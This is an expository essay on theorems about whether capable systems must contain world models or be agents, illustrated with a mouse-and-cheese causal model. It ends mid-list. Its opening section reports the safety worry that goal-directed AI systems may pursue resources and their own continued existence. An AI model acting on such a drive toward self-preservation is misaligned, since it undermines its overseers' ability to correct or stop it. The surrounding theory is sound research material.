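# Causal definitions of agency as conclusions of necessity theorems

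## What would a theorem have to show to prove that a capable system is an agent?

A necessity theorem shows that any system that performs well enough on every task in a stated range must have a certain structure, whatever its design or origin. Most published theorems of this form conclude that a competent system has a world model, meaning information from which one can predict what each available action would lead to. This does not establish agency, because an agent, in the sense common to philosophy and computer science, has goals and acts to achieve them. To prove that capable systems are agents, a theorem would need a definition of agency precise enough to use in its conclusion.

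The question matters in practice for AI safety. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) warn in *Discovering Agents* that systems which pursue goals competently may be dangerous, because goal-directed behaviour can go wrong in situations their designers did not foresee and many different goals favour acquiring resources and staying in existence. Some researchers would avoid the danger by building systems that only predict. Such plans would have to give up capability for safety if broad competence forced a system to be an agent, but otherwise they might achieve both.

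Control theorists have long known how to build an optimal controller around a running estimate of the world's hidden state. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, points out that this shows only that such an estimate is enough for good control. It leaves open whether every good controller has one. A necessity theorem has to rule out every competent system that lacks the structure.

In *Selection Theorems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, John Wentworth (2021) named this kind of work and set out a research programme for it. He loosely defines a selection theorem as a result about which kinds of agent a process such as natural selection, machine-learning training or market competition will favour across a broad class of environments. The theorem need not mention selection; it can instead establish a general property of the best-performing systems. An agent's "type signature", in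 his usage, describes its main components, what passes between them and between the agent and its environment, and how this abstract description relates to the underlying physical system. He also lists separate questions about world models, goals and agents as wholes, including "Does agent-like behavior imply agent-like internal architecture?"

Wentworth's main example of what an existing theorem can leave out comes from coherence theorems, which conclude that any betting strategy that no other strategy beats across the board is equivalent to maximising expected utility. This equivalence is only behavioural, and the theorems do not locate a utility function anywhere in the system. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of representation theorems, the wider family of results that infer beliefs and utilities from consistent choices.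 They point out that it may be possible to fit a utility function and beliefs even to a policy that acts purely at random.

In a review of Wentworth's post, forum user DragonGod objected that the systems that end up mattering need not be agents, and gave base large language models as examples of powerful systems that do not fit the usual picture of an agent. Theorems only about agents would miss such systems. This is a good objection to theorems that assume agency, but it has less force against a theorem whose premise is only about performance, because the theorem would then derive that the system is an agent.

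### Why a world model is not a goal

Richens and colleagues describe how a policy (the rule by which a system's action depends on what it observes), a goal and a world model can each be derived from the other two. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a model. Their own theorem recovers the model from a policy and the goals it can achieve. An experimenter gives the system these goals as instructions, such as eventually reaching a given state, so the theorem doesn't show what the system would pursue if it were given no goals.

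A system's world model also doesn't determine its goal. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an accurate causal model of an environment is enough to compute the best policy for any utility function defined on that environment's variables. A mouse that wants the cheese and a mouse that wants to avoid it can use the same knowledge of where it is. A system could even have a model without using it. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows that a policy encodes a world model, but not that the system plans with it.

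To derive goal-directedness from competence, a theorem needs a definition of goal-directedness, and the theory of causal models supplies the language for one. One might object that no derivation is needed, because a system that competently achieves goals is already pursuing them. Richens and Everitt write in roughly this spirit when they describe agents as adaptive, goal-directed systems and then prove that such agents learn causal models. Goal-directedness is therefore part of their theorem's setup rather than something it proves.

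### The mouse and the cheese

Kenton and colleagues use a small example that illustrates all the basic concepts. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and makes a choice, D, to go left or right. The floor is icy, so its final position X matches its choice with probability p = 0.75 and is the opposite square otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility U is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise.

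A structural causal model is a set of variables, here the choice D, the position X and the utility U, each with a rule that computes its value from its direct causes and some random noise. The choice causes the position, and the position causes the utility. A hard intervention fixes a variable at some value, so that its causes no longer affect it. If someone lifts the mouse into the right-hand square, for example, its choice no longer makes any difference. A soft intervention replaces a variable's rule with another one, as when someone salts the ice and raises p, or moves the cheese so that q falls to 0.1. Richens and Everitt mostly use a narrower class, local interventions, which transform a variable's value in a way that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as swapping left and right. One can specify these without knowing which variables cause which.

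A causal influence diagram turns the causal model into a decision problem by sorting the variables into three kinds. Decision nodes (squares) are set by a decision-maker, chance nodes (circles) follow fixed rules, and utility nodes (diamonds) are what the decision-maker tries to maximize. In the example, D is a decision, X is chance and U is utility. The policy supplies the rule for the decision node, which the diagram leaves open. Arrows into a decision node show what the decision-maker can observe before deciding. Since this mouse observes nothing, its policy is a single number r, the probability that it goes right.

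Expected utility is the average utility that a policy earns. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is 0.70 with the original numbers. If it goes left, the probability is 0.30. A policy's regret is how far it falls below the best attainable expected utility in the same environment, so a mouse that goes right with probability r has a regret of 0.4(1 − r). The same arithmetic for four versions of the environment gives:

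| Environment | Expected utility of going right | Expected utility of going left | Best choice | Regret of a mouse that always goes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.75, q = 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right | 0 |
| p = 0.75, q = 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left | 0.40 |
| p = 0.25, q = 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left | 0.40 |
| p = 0.25, q = 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right | 0 |

The "best choice" column is an example of a policy map, a function from each version of the environment to the policy that the system adopts in it. Richens and Everitt write it as a policy with one extra input, a label for the change that has occurred. The always-right mouse has a constant policy map, yet in two of the four environments it behaves just like a mouse that has worked the problem out. A competence premise therefore rules out a constant policy map only if its environments call for different actions. Richens and Everitt assume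 that they do, and Nayebi imposes a similar condition to exclude evaluations that a system could pass by always giving the same answer.

The policy map is easy to confuse with the policy. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant in which the mouse sees where the cheese is before it moves. If that mouse always heads for the cheese, its movements differ between trials, but it follows one policy throughout, and it can keep that policy however often the cheese is on the left. If the mouse is on ice so slippery that it usually ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose, the best policy becomes to head away from the cheese, and only then does the policy map have to give a different policy.

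The mouse can adapt its policy to a change in the environment only if information about the change reaches it in time. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions made before the policy is chosen, to which an agent can adapt, from interventions made afterwards, to which it cannot. The first kind could mean moving the cheese for many trials in a row until the mouse's habits have settled, and the second could mean moving it once without warning. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends this distinction to cases with several agents, only some of whom know of an intervention. The distinction determines what counts as a fair test in a necessity theorem, because poor performance after an unannounced change may reflect only missing information.

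### Four tests for a conclusion

In the diagram for the mouse, D was drawn as a square, which marks it as a decision and so assumes that the mouse is an agent. A theorem that proved agency would have to prove that D is a decision. The four tests below are a working standard for judging whether a proposed conclusion is worth proving. They do not come from any one author, but each guards against a failure that the literature illustrates.

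The theorem's conclusion should apply to a trained network. Developers usually train a network, fix its weights and deploy it, and people argue about whether the deployed network is an agent. A criterion that covers only the training process, or only systems that keep learning, would exclude it. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their own definition generally excludes policies learnt by reinforcement once they are trained.

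The theorem should prove a property that some systems lack, because a property that everything has would not distinguish capable systems from any others. Definitions of agency can easily be this broad. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) define an agent as a variable whose policy is always a best response for some utility function, and they note that every variable qualifies if the utility function may be constant. For example, if a mouse is equally content in every square of a grid, all its policies are optimal. They therefore single out non-trivial agents, whose behaviour must differ between at least two settings of their surroundings. A property that some systems lack can still classify systems wrongly. Kenton and colleagues describe a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. It is optimal for reducing the flow, but they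 do not want to count it as an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

The conclusion should also add something to the premise. Suppose a theorem assumes that the mouse goes right when the cheese is usually on the right and left when it is usually on the left, and concludes that the mouse's choice depends on where the cheese usually is. The proof is valid, but the conclusion only restates the premise. Real cases are harder to spot. Researchers who study the internals of networks sometimes argue that a network has a world model because altering its internal representation of the world changes its behaviour as if the world itself had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that demanding this consistency is close to assuming a causal world model from the start. The requirement is a matter of degree, since every valid conclusion is in some sense already in its premises,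 and a theorem meets it to the extent that the conclusion takes work to derive.

Finally, the conclusion should hold for imperfect systems. No real system has zero regret in every environment, so a theorem that covers only perfect systems applies to no real one. Richens and Everitt first prove their theorem for optimal policies and then extend it to policies with some regret. The recovered causal model is then approximate, and its error grows in proportion to regret while regret is small. Nayebi weakens the premise further, requiring only low regret on average over the tasks. But the premise can't allow too much regret. A mouse that tosses a coin earns 0.5 in all four environments in the table, a regret of 0.2 each time. A premise that allows a regret of 0.2 therefore includes the coin-tosser, so no true theorem with that premise can conclude that a system has a property the coin-tosser lacks.

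Two formal criteria are precise enough for these tests. Under the causal definition of Kenton and colleagues, a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. MacDermott and colleagues introduced maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by assuming it acts uniformly at random.

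## What have existing theorems shown that capable systems must contain?

Most existing necessity theorems show that a competent system's policy contains information about its environment, which an outsider can extract by observing the system's choices. A few show instead that the system's memory must distinguish between situations that look alike. All of them assume a goal, or at least a standard of success, rather than deriving it.

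### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator acts to keep an outcome steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible (minimises its entropy) must have a deterministic policy. Such a regulator always responds to the same state of the system with the same action. The word "model" in the title refers to this policy, because it assigns an action to each state. This result is much weaker than the claim that competent control requires a world model, which people often cite the theorem as proving.

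Entropy measures how evenly probability spreads over the possible outcomes. If a regulator randomises between two actions with different outcomes, it can lower the entropy by shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common, so a regulator that minimises entropy doesn't randomise in this way. This argument doesn't require the action to vary with the state. Suppose shutting a valve keeps a tank at the same level whatever the weather. A regulator that always shuts the valve has perfect control and a deterministic policy, but nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. Richens and Everitt read the theorem even more weakly, as saying only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state. The theorem also covers only regulators that reach the minimum, so it implies nothing about one that is merely good.

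### A causal model from adapting to changed environments

Richens and Everitt's theorem applies to a system that makes a single decision after observing some of the variables in its environment. The premise is that the system has low regret under every local intervention on the environment's variables, including interventions that hide an observation, and under every random mixture of these interventions, such as forcing the cheese to the left with probability 0.3 and otherwise leaving it alone. The system is told which change has occurred but gets no practice in the changed environment. Being told makes the task easier, so a system that has to discover the change for itself needs at least the same knowledge.

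The theorem also assumes that the decision doesn't affect any part of the environment that the utility depends on. Image classification satisfies this assumption, but the mouse's task doesn't, because the mouse's choice affects its position. The assumption also excludes most of reinforcement learning, where actions change the state of the environment. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove the assumption, since it mainly simplifies the proofs. Yamin, Deka and colleagues report in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) that Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan have since extended the result to sequential problems without this assumption.

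The conclusion is that the system's policies under all these changes determine a causal model of every variable that influences the utility, including variables the system never observes. The proof works by finding the mixtures of interventions at which the best decision switches. The mouse example satisfies the assumption about decisions if the mouse is replaced by a guesser who says where the cheese is and earns 1 for being right. The cheese is on the right with a probability q unknown to the experimenter, who announces that she will force it to the left with probability m. The cheese is then on the right with probability (1 − m)q, so the best guess switches from right to left when this falls to one half. If an optimal guesser switches at m = 4/9, the experimenter can work out that q = 0.5 ÷ (5/9) = 0.9 without looking at the cheese.

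The experimenter can detect causal links in a similar way. Suppose that a lamp is usually lit when the cheese is on the right. The lamp might control the machine that places the cheese, or the cheese might press a switch that lights the lamp. When the experimenter announces that she will force the lamp off, an optimal guesser changes its guess if the lamp controls the cheese and keeps it otherwise. Past observations could look the same in both cases, but a guesser with low regret under such changes has to respond correctly in whichever case is real.

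The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions require an exact coincidence. For example, one variable might affect the spread of another but not its average, while expected utility depends only on the average. Changing the first variable would then never change the best decision, so nothing about that variable could be inferred from the decisions.

An imperfect guesser may switch a little early or late. If its regret can be as high as 0.1, it may switch anywhere between a 55% and a 45% chance that the cheese is on the right, and the experimenter's estimate of q could be anything from 0.82 to 1. The recovered graph may omit weak causal links, because getting them wrong adds less regret than the limit allows. The proof also assumes that the experimenter has unlimited, exact access to the policy. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how many experiments she would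 need if each one gave her only one action sampled from the policy.

### Transition probabilities from following instructions

Richens and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. Their environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action taken in one state leads to another. The system always observes the current state and can eventually reach any state from any other. It receives its goal as an input. The simplest goals are to be in a given state now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these in a fixed order. An either-or goal can be met by completing any one of several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may be asked to either repair a machine or find an engineer. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

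The premise is that the system follows a deterministic policy with failure rate at most δ. For every goal up to depth n, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest probability that any policy could achieve. The theorem concludes that the policy determines an estimate of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the mouse on the icy floor (P = 0.75), the formula gives:

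| Goal depth | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Even a system that usually fails must therefore have an accurate model if its performance guarantee covers long enough goals. When δ is small and n is large, the model's error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n plus 1/n. The bound is weak for rare events. At a goal depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error bound for a transition that happens once in a thousand attempts is about 0.005, five times the transition's probability, so the system could be competent without having learnt that the event is possible.

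The experimenter extracts a probability by offering the system a series of bets. Suppose she wants to know how often the mouse ends up on the right when it tries to go right from the middle square. She asks it to make ten attempts, returning to the middle after each one, and to commit at the start to one of two outcomes: at most r attempts end on the right, or more than r do. The mouse succeeds if the outcome it chose occurs. In Nayebi's version, the first action marks the choice. The experimenter only needs to see this choice, so the mouse never has to make the attempts. She repeats the question for each r from 0 to 10 and notes where the choice changes.

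An optimal mouse chooses the more likely option. If the true probability of success is 0.75, the chance of at most seven successes in ten attempts is 0.47 and the chance of at most eight is 0.76, so the mouse bets on "more than r" for r = 0 to 7 and on "at most r" from r = 8. Nayebi's formula subtracts a half from the number of thresholds at which the mouse bets on "more than r" and divides by the number of attempts, which gives (8 − 0.5)/10 = 0.75. The exact match is a coincidence, because ten attempts can only give estimates in steps of 0.1.

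A mouse with a failure rate of 0.2 can make the wrong bet at r = 7, where the two options have chances of 0.47 and 0.53, but not at r = 6, where they have chances of 0.22 and 0.78. The experimenter's estimate is therefore either 0.65 or 0.75. With more attempts, the proportion of successes clusters more tightly around the true probability and close calls occupy a narrower range, so depth can compensate for a high failure rate.

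The same reasoning does not hold for short-sighted systems. Richens and colleagues prove that if a system is optimal only for goals it must achieve with its next action, its policy places no limits on the individual transition probabilities. A mouse that wants to be on the right after one step only needs to know which action is more likely to get it there. It would make the same choice whether the two actions succeeded with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.02 and 0.01.

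Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's premise with a useful failure rate. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents had mastered. The theorem's worst-case premise therefore seems stricter than the extraction requires, at least in small environments.

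Transition probabilities contain less information than the causal model that Richens and Everitt recover. If a state includes both the lamp and the cheese, the same transition probabilities are almost always compatible with either one affecting the other within a time step. A system can plan for any goal without knowing which affects which, but it needs to know this to predict what happens when someone tampers with the lamp. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

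### Random policies, average performance and a single reward

Real systems often act partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to random policies, but only for failure rates below one half. A system with a failure rate of one half can choose at random on every either-or goal, and its choices then reveal nothing. Even below that limit, the error depends more strongly on the failure rate than it does for deterministic policies.

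Nayebi also allows random policies and requires low regret only on average over the bets. His proof starts with how much a wrong choice lowers the success rate. In a bet where one side wins with probability ½ + m and the other with probability ½ − m, a system that picks the wrong side with probability w loses a fraction w × 4m/(1 + 2m) of the best possible success rate. On a 75–25 bet, a loss of 10% means the system picks the wrong side only 15% of the time. On a 51–49 bet, it could pick the wrong side every time and lose only 4%. A system with low average regret must therefore usually pick the likelier side when the odds are clearly uneven, but not when they are nearly even.

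If a bet counts as clear-cut when the split is 75–25 or more lopsided, Nayebi's bound on the average error in the recovered transition probabilities is about 1.7/√n plus 1.5 times the average regret, plus a term that shrinks as 1/n. Deeper goals don't reduce the regret term. This limitation comes from the weaker premise, because a system that does well on average could have learnt nothing about some transitions.

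He also considers systems that see only part of their environment's state. For these systems, a simple bet on whether a future event will occur reveals only whether its probability is above or below one half, so an optimal system could bet the same way in two environments where the probabilities differ. To recover the probability itself, the experimenter has the system choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known odds. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the mean squared error is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). Ten lotteries and no regret would give a root-mean-square error of at most 0.05.

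*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) weakens a different part of the premise by assuming a policy that is optimal for a single reward function instead of a whole family of goals. The environment has n states and m actions, and every set of transition probabilities is initially equally likely. The policy is deterministic, has no memory and maximises a reward that differs between at least two states. Learning which policy is optimal then provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

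The proof uses the number of possible policies, which is mⁿ because a policy selects one of m actions in each of n states. If one policy is optimal in some environment, swapping the effects of the actions gives an equally probable environment in which another policy is optimal. Each policy is therefore equally likely to be optimal, and ties have probability zero. Identifying the optimal policy narrows down the possible environments by a factor of mⁿ, which provides n log₂ m bits of information. For 20 states and five actions, this is about 46 bits, whereas a full description of the environment would require 1,900 independent transition probabilities.

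A constant policy also provides n log m bits under this theorem. If someone learns that always taking the same action is optimal, they can rule out every environment where it isn't. The information comes as much from knowing that the policy is optimal as from the policy itself, so the result doesn't distinguish a system that worked out what to do from one that happens to have the right habit. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form a world model takes inside a system, and they leave open how much information a slightly suboptimal policy would provide.

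### What memory has to keep apart

Nayebi proves theorems about what a system must remember, as do Yamin and colleagues. Both use "memory" to mean any summary of the system's past through which the past affects its choices. If two histories leave the system with the same memory, it must respond to them in the same way, or with the same probabilities if it acts at random.

Suppose that two histories end with the same observation, but a certain event has a 75% chance of following one and a 25% chance of following the other. A system that doesn't remember the difference has to bet the same way in both cases, so its average success rate is at least a third lower than the best attainable rate. Nayebi's theorem generalises this by showing that a system's average regret is at least one third of the proportion of its evaluation in which it confuses histories like these, so a system with low enough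 regret can't confuse them often. If the odds are closer to even, the fraction is smaller than one third.

He also shows that two systems whose regret approaches zero on the same tests must have memory states that correspond one to one, provided that neither remembers more than the tests require. The systems' memory states must therefore match up to relabelling, but the result doesn't determine how either system stores its memories or computes with them. It also doesn't imply that a system must remember a difference that no test requires.

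Yamin and colleagues study an agent that doesn't know which of several environments it is in. They assume that any near-optimal policy passes through a certain state, and that the best actions there differ completely between two of the environments. If one policy is near-optimal in both, its distribution of memory states on reaching that state must differ between the two environments. This is because the policy must usually select a good action in each environment, no action is good in both, and the action depends on the environment only through memory.

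The better the agent performs, the more its memory distributions in the two environments must differ. Suppose an agent always reaches the state, would lose 1 unit of value by choosing wrongly there, and falls 0.1 short of the optimum in each environment. Ignoring discounting, the total variation distance between its memory distributions is then at least 0.8, on a scale where 0 means they are identical and 1 means they never overlap. The guarantee disappears once the shortfall in each environment reaches half the value lost by a wrong choice.

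To test this, Yamin and colleagues built ForkWorld, a corridor that ends in a fork, with the controls for up and down swapped in some episodes. They averaged the results over eight training runs. A network without memory reached its target in 19% of episodes, worse than the 50% expected from picking an arm at random. Networks with memory succeeded in 75–88% of episodes, and a memoryless network that received a label for the controls always succeeded. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict from a network's internal activity at the fork whether the controls were swapped. On the first visit, the classifier did no better than chance, since nothing in the corridor shows whether they are swapped. After the agent had tried an arm and come back, the classifier was at least 97% accurate for networks with memory and still at chance for the memoryless one.

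These results fit the idea behind the theorem better than its exact conditions. The theorem compares the agent with a policy tailored to the environment, which would pick the correct arm immediately and never return to the fork. An agent that must try an arm to learn how the controls work performs too far below that policy for the guarantee to apply.

A second theorem by Yamin and colleagues shows that one can decode approximate transition probabilities from the agent's memory. But beyond good performance, the theorem assumes that the memory suffices to predict how well each action would do on a set of one-step test goals. The values of these goals are themselves predictions about the next state, so the premise already contains most of the world model.

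### Where the goals come from

None of these theorems shows that a system has a goal. Each takes a standard of success as given:

| Theorem | Assumed standard of success | What follows | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good regulator theorem | A predictable outcome | A deterministic policy | Policy |
| Richens and Everitt | One utility function, in many environments | A causal model | Policy |
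| Richens and colleagues | Many instructed goals, in one environment | Transition probabilities | Policy |
| Nayebi | Bets chosen by an evaluator | Predictions and distinctions between histories | Policy and memory |
| Yamin and colleagues | Instructed goals, in several unlabelled environments | Distinctions between environments | Memory |
| Harwood and colleagues | One reward function | n log m bits about the environment | Policy |

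The experimenter also relies on the assumed goal when she extracts the model. She inferred that the cheese was on the right with probability 0.9 because she knew that the guesser earned the same amount for either correct guess. If it earned twice as much for a correct guess of "right", the same switch at m = 4/9 would imply a probability of 0.6. The guesser's behaviour in this experiment fits both combinations of goal and environment, so she needs to know either the goal or the environment to infer the other.

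Harwood and colleagues' proof similarly implies that someone who sees an optimal policy but knows nothing about the environment learns nothing about which reward the policy maximises, because every policy is optimal in an equal share of environments whatever the reward function.

Richens and colleagues also describe a version of their theorem about the system's own beliefs. This version assumes that the system's policy is nearly optimal according to its own model of the world, rather than that it succeeds in the real environment. The procedure then recovers that model, accurate or not. But this version assumes that the system has a world model, and the experimenter still supplies the goals.

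Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal, but Richens and colleagues note that it can fully determine the reward function only from optimal policies in several environments. Even then, it assumes that the system is maximising a reward.

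## How does the causal definition decide that something is an agent's decision?

Kenton and colleagues build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that agents are systems moved by reasons. An agent acts as it does because it expects the action to lead to something it wants. For example, a firm may set its price to maximise profit. If it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably change its price. Kenton and colleagues capture this without mentioning reasons or wants, by defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences.

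The rock that blocks the pipe fails this test. A plug that a plumber cut to fit may block the water equally well, so someone who measured only the flow through the actual pipe couldn't tell it from the rock. But the plumber would have cut a bigger plug for a wider pipe. The plug therefore adapts only when considered together with the plumber, just as a thermostat adapts only when considered together with its designers.

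Kenton and colleagues use the rock to criticise an earlier formal definition, proposed by Orseau, McGill and Legg in 2018, which counts a system as an agent if assuming that it pursues an objective allows a shorter description of its behaviour. The definition considers only what the system actually does, so it may count the rock as an agent. It also has trouble with very simple systems. A mouse that can only go left or right has a policy too short for any objective to compress, yet the mouse can still change its policy when the ice or the cheese changes.

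### Variables for rules as well as events

An ordinary causal model of the mouse has a fixed rule for each variable. A mechanised structural causal model adds variables for the rules themselves, so that one can ask whether the mouse's rule would change if the other rules did. Its object-level variables describe what happens in one episode, and each has exactly one mechanism variable, which sets how it depends on its direct causes. For the mouse, the mechanism variables are its policy r, which governs the choice D; the ice parameter p, which governs the position X; and the cheese parameter q, which governs the utility U.

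The model also allows arrows between mechanism variables. An arrow from q to r means that the mouse's policy depends on where the cheese usually is. Arrows between mechanism variables can form a loop, unlike those between object-level variables, because two players can each adapt to the other's strategy.

Causal modellers commonly assume that there are no arrows between mechanisms. For example, the relationship between altitude and air temperature follows from physics and is the same in a mountainous country as in a flat one. Kenton and colleagues point out that this assumption fails wherever there is an agent, because an agent's policy depends on the mechanisms that determine what its actions achieve. The arrow from q to r represents the mouse's response to the cheese's usual location, which it can learn from earlier trials. The arrow therefore doesn't run backwards in time, even though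 the mouse chooses before it finds out whether it gets the cheese.

Repeated trials also give the mechanism variables a practical meaning. The experimenter changes p by altering the ice in every trial. She measures r by waiting until the mouse's habits have settled and then counting its choices over many trials, though an exact measurement would take infinitely many.

Kenton and colleagues show how such repetition produces an arrow between mechanisms, using an algorithm that repeatedly picks an arm of a slot machine and receives a payout. Its policy in the second round depends on which arm it picked in the first round and what it won, and those winnings depended on the machine's odds. Leaving the first round's events out of the model turns this into a direct effect of the odds on the second round's policy. Treating the odds in both rounds as one variable, and the policies as another, then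 gives a single arrow from the odds to the policy.

### When an arrow marks a goal

An arrow into a policy shows only that the policy responds to something. The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but it wants only the cheese. Other mechanisms respond to changes without any goal. Kenton and colleagues therefore single out terminal edges, the arrows between mechanism variables that mark a goal valued for its own sake.

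The causal definition relies on structural mechanism interventions, which an agent can learn about. Such an intervention sets a variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its object-level causes. Setting p to 0.5 does this to the mouse's position, because the mouse is then equally likely to end up in either square whichever way it tries to go. Setting q to 0.5 does this to the utility, because the chance of cheese is then the same in both squares.

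Suppose that the mechanism of a variable V responds to the mechanism of another variable W. The arrow from W's mechanism to V's is terminal if it meets two conditions:

- **W matters for itself.** V's mechanism can still respond to W's after structural mechanism interventions have stopped W from affecting the variables it directly causes.
- **V responds because of its effects.** V's mechanism no longer responds to W's once structural mechanism interventions have stopped V from affecting the variables it directly causes.

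The requirement that W matter for its own sake separates goals from means. If a mouse wants to be on the right only because the cheese is usually there, it stops caring about its position once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. A mouse that also liked the right-hand square for its warmth would still care, and its position would then count as one of its goals.

The requirement about V's effects excludes mechanisms that respond for reasons other than those effects. Suppose a company fits a statistical model to its users' past clicks and scores its recommendations by the number of clicks the model predicts. If users began to react differently to recommendations, the fitted model would change, and so would the rule that produces the score. The score's mechanism therefore responds to the mechanism of the users' reactions. But it would respond in the same way if the score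 affected nothing else, so the arrow between the two mechanisms isn't terminal and the score isn't a decision.

### Finding and labelling the arrows

Leave-one-out causal discovery finds the arrows by testing every ordered pair of variables. To test for an arrow from W to V, the experimenter fixes all the other variables, sets W to one value and then to another, and checks whether the distribution of V changes. If it changes for at least one choice of the fixed values, she draws the arrow. Since everything else stays fixed, W can't be affecting V through a third variable. The procedure works even if the arrows form loops.

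Algorithm 1 applies this procedure to object-level and mechanism variables together. It first checks that the resulting graph has exactly one mechanism variable leading to each object-level variable. Then, for each arrow between mechanisms, it repeats the experiment, first with W and then with V disconnected from its effects, and labels the arrow terminal if it meets both conditions.

The mouse's expected utility from going right exceeds its expected utility from going left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1). With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, this advantage is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. One factor depends only on the ice and the other only on the cheese, so reversing either one reverses the best choice, and setting either to zero makes the choice irrelevant. The experiments on an optimal mouse come out as follows:

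| Experiment | Fixed | Changed | Advantage of going right | Mouse's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does r respond to p? | q = 0.9 | p from 0.75 to 0.25 | 0.4 to −0.4 | right to left |
| Does r respond to q? | p = 0.75 | q from 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.4 to −0.4 | right to left |
| Does r respond to p when position doesn't affect the chance of cheese? | q = 0.5 | p from 0.75 to 0.25 | 0 to 0 | no change |
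| Does r respond to q when the choice doesn't affect position? | p = 0.5 | q from 0.9 to 0.1 | 0 to 0 | no change |

Flipping p or q changes the mouse's policy, so arrows run from both p and q to r. The arrow from p to r is not terminal, because the mouse stops adapting to the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The arrow from q to r is terminal, because the utility U affects nothing else in the model and so there is nothing to disconnect it from. The mouse's response to q disappears when its choice no longer affects where it ends up.

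The change in p must be large enough to alter the mouse's best choice. Raising p from 0.75 to 0.9 would leave right as the best choice, so an experimenter who tried only that change would miss the arrow from p to r. No arrows lead from r to p or q, because neither the ice nor the cheese adapts to the mouse's habits.

The full procedure can require many experiments. If each of the mouse model's six variables had only two possible values, there would be 30 ordered pairs and 16 settings of the other four variables for each pair, or up to 480 comparisons. With 20 such variables, the maximum is about 100 million. In a comment on Kenton and colleagues' post about the paper, Kenton estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. That estimate accounts for the number of pairs but not for the number of settings of the remaining variables, which grows exponentially.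 The paper notes that faster discovery methods exist if experimenters are willing to make further assumptions.

### From terminal edges to agents

Algorithm 2 turns the labelled graph into a causal influence diagram, or, if there are several agents, into the equivalent diagram of a game. If a terminal edge leads from W's mechanism to V's, the algorithm classes V as a decision and W as a utility. All remaining object-level variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if a chain of terminal edges connects their mechanisms, regardless of the edges' direction.

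The mouse's graph has one terminal edge, from q to r. The choice D is therefore a decision, U is the utility it serves, and both belong to one agent. The position X is a chance variable. In a model where X causes Y and Y causes Z, with no arrows between their mechanisms, the algorithm finds no agents.

Kenton and colleagues' main example with two agents is an actor–critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The actor takes an action, which leads to a new state and so to a reward. The critic predicts the reward for each possible action. In their model, the actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, and the critic's utility increases as that prediction gets closer to the actual reward. One terminal edge connects the actor's policy to the predicted reward, and another connects the critic's policy to the accuracy of the prediction. Nothing connects these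 two edges, so the algorithm finds two agents.

The leave-one-out method explains why, surprisingly, the actor's policy has no direct arrow from the mechanism that links actions to states. The actor follows the critic's predictions, so while the critic's policy is held fixed, the actor has no reason to change when actions start leading to different states. When the critic's policy is free to change, it adapts because its old predictions have become inaccurate, and the actor then follows the new ones.

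Neither part maximises reward, but the system as a whole appears to. Kenton and colleagues say that a coarser model, which leaves out the critic and its predictions, accurately describes the system as a single agent pursuing reward. Jørgensen and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues gave no argument for this, and supply one using causal abstraction, the theory of when a simpler causal model faithfully represents a more detailed one.

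### What Theorem 1 assumes and proves

The two algorithms will find an agent's decision under fairly mild conditions. The model has to include the agent's utility or something through which the decision affects it, and this variable has to matter enough to shape the agent's policy. The experimenter must be able to make changes that alter the best policy, and the agent must be able to learn of them. These conditions don't prevent false positives, however. To guarantee a fully correct diagram, Kenton and colleagues make five assumptions:

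1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form a single group, linked by the routes through which its decisions affect its utilities. Each group includes at least one decision and one utility, and no link joins the groups of different agents.
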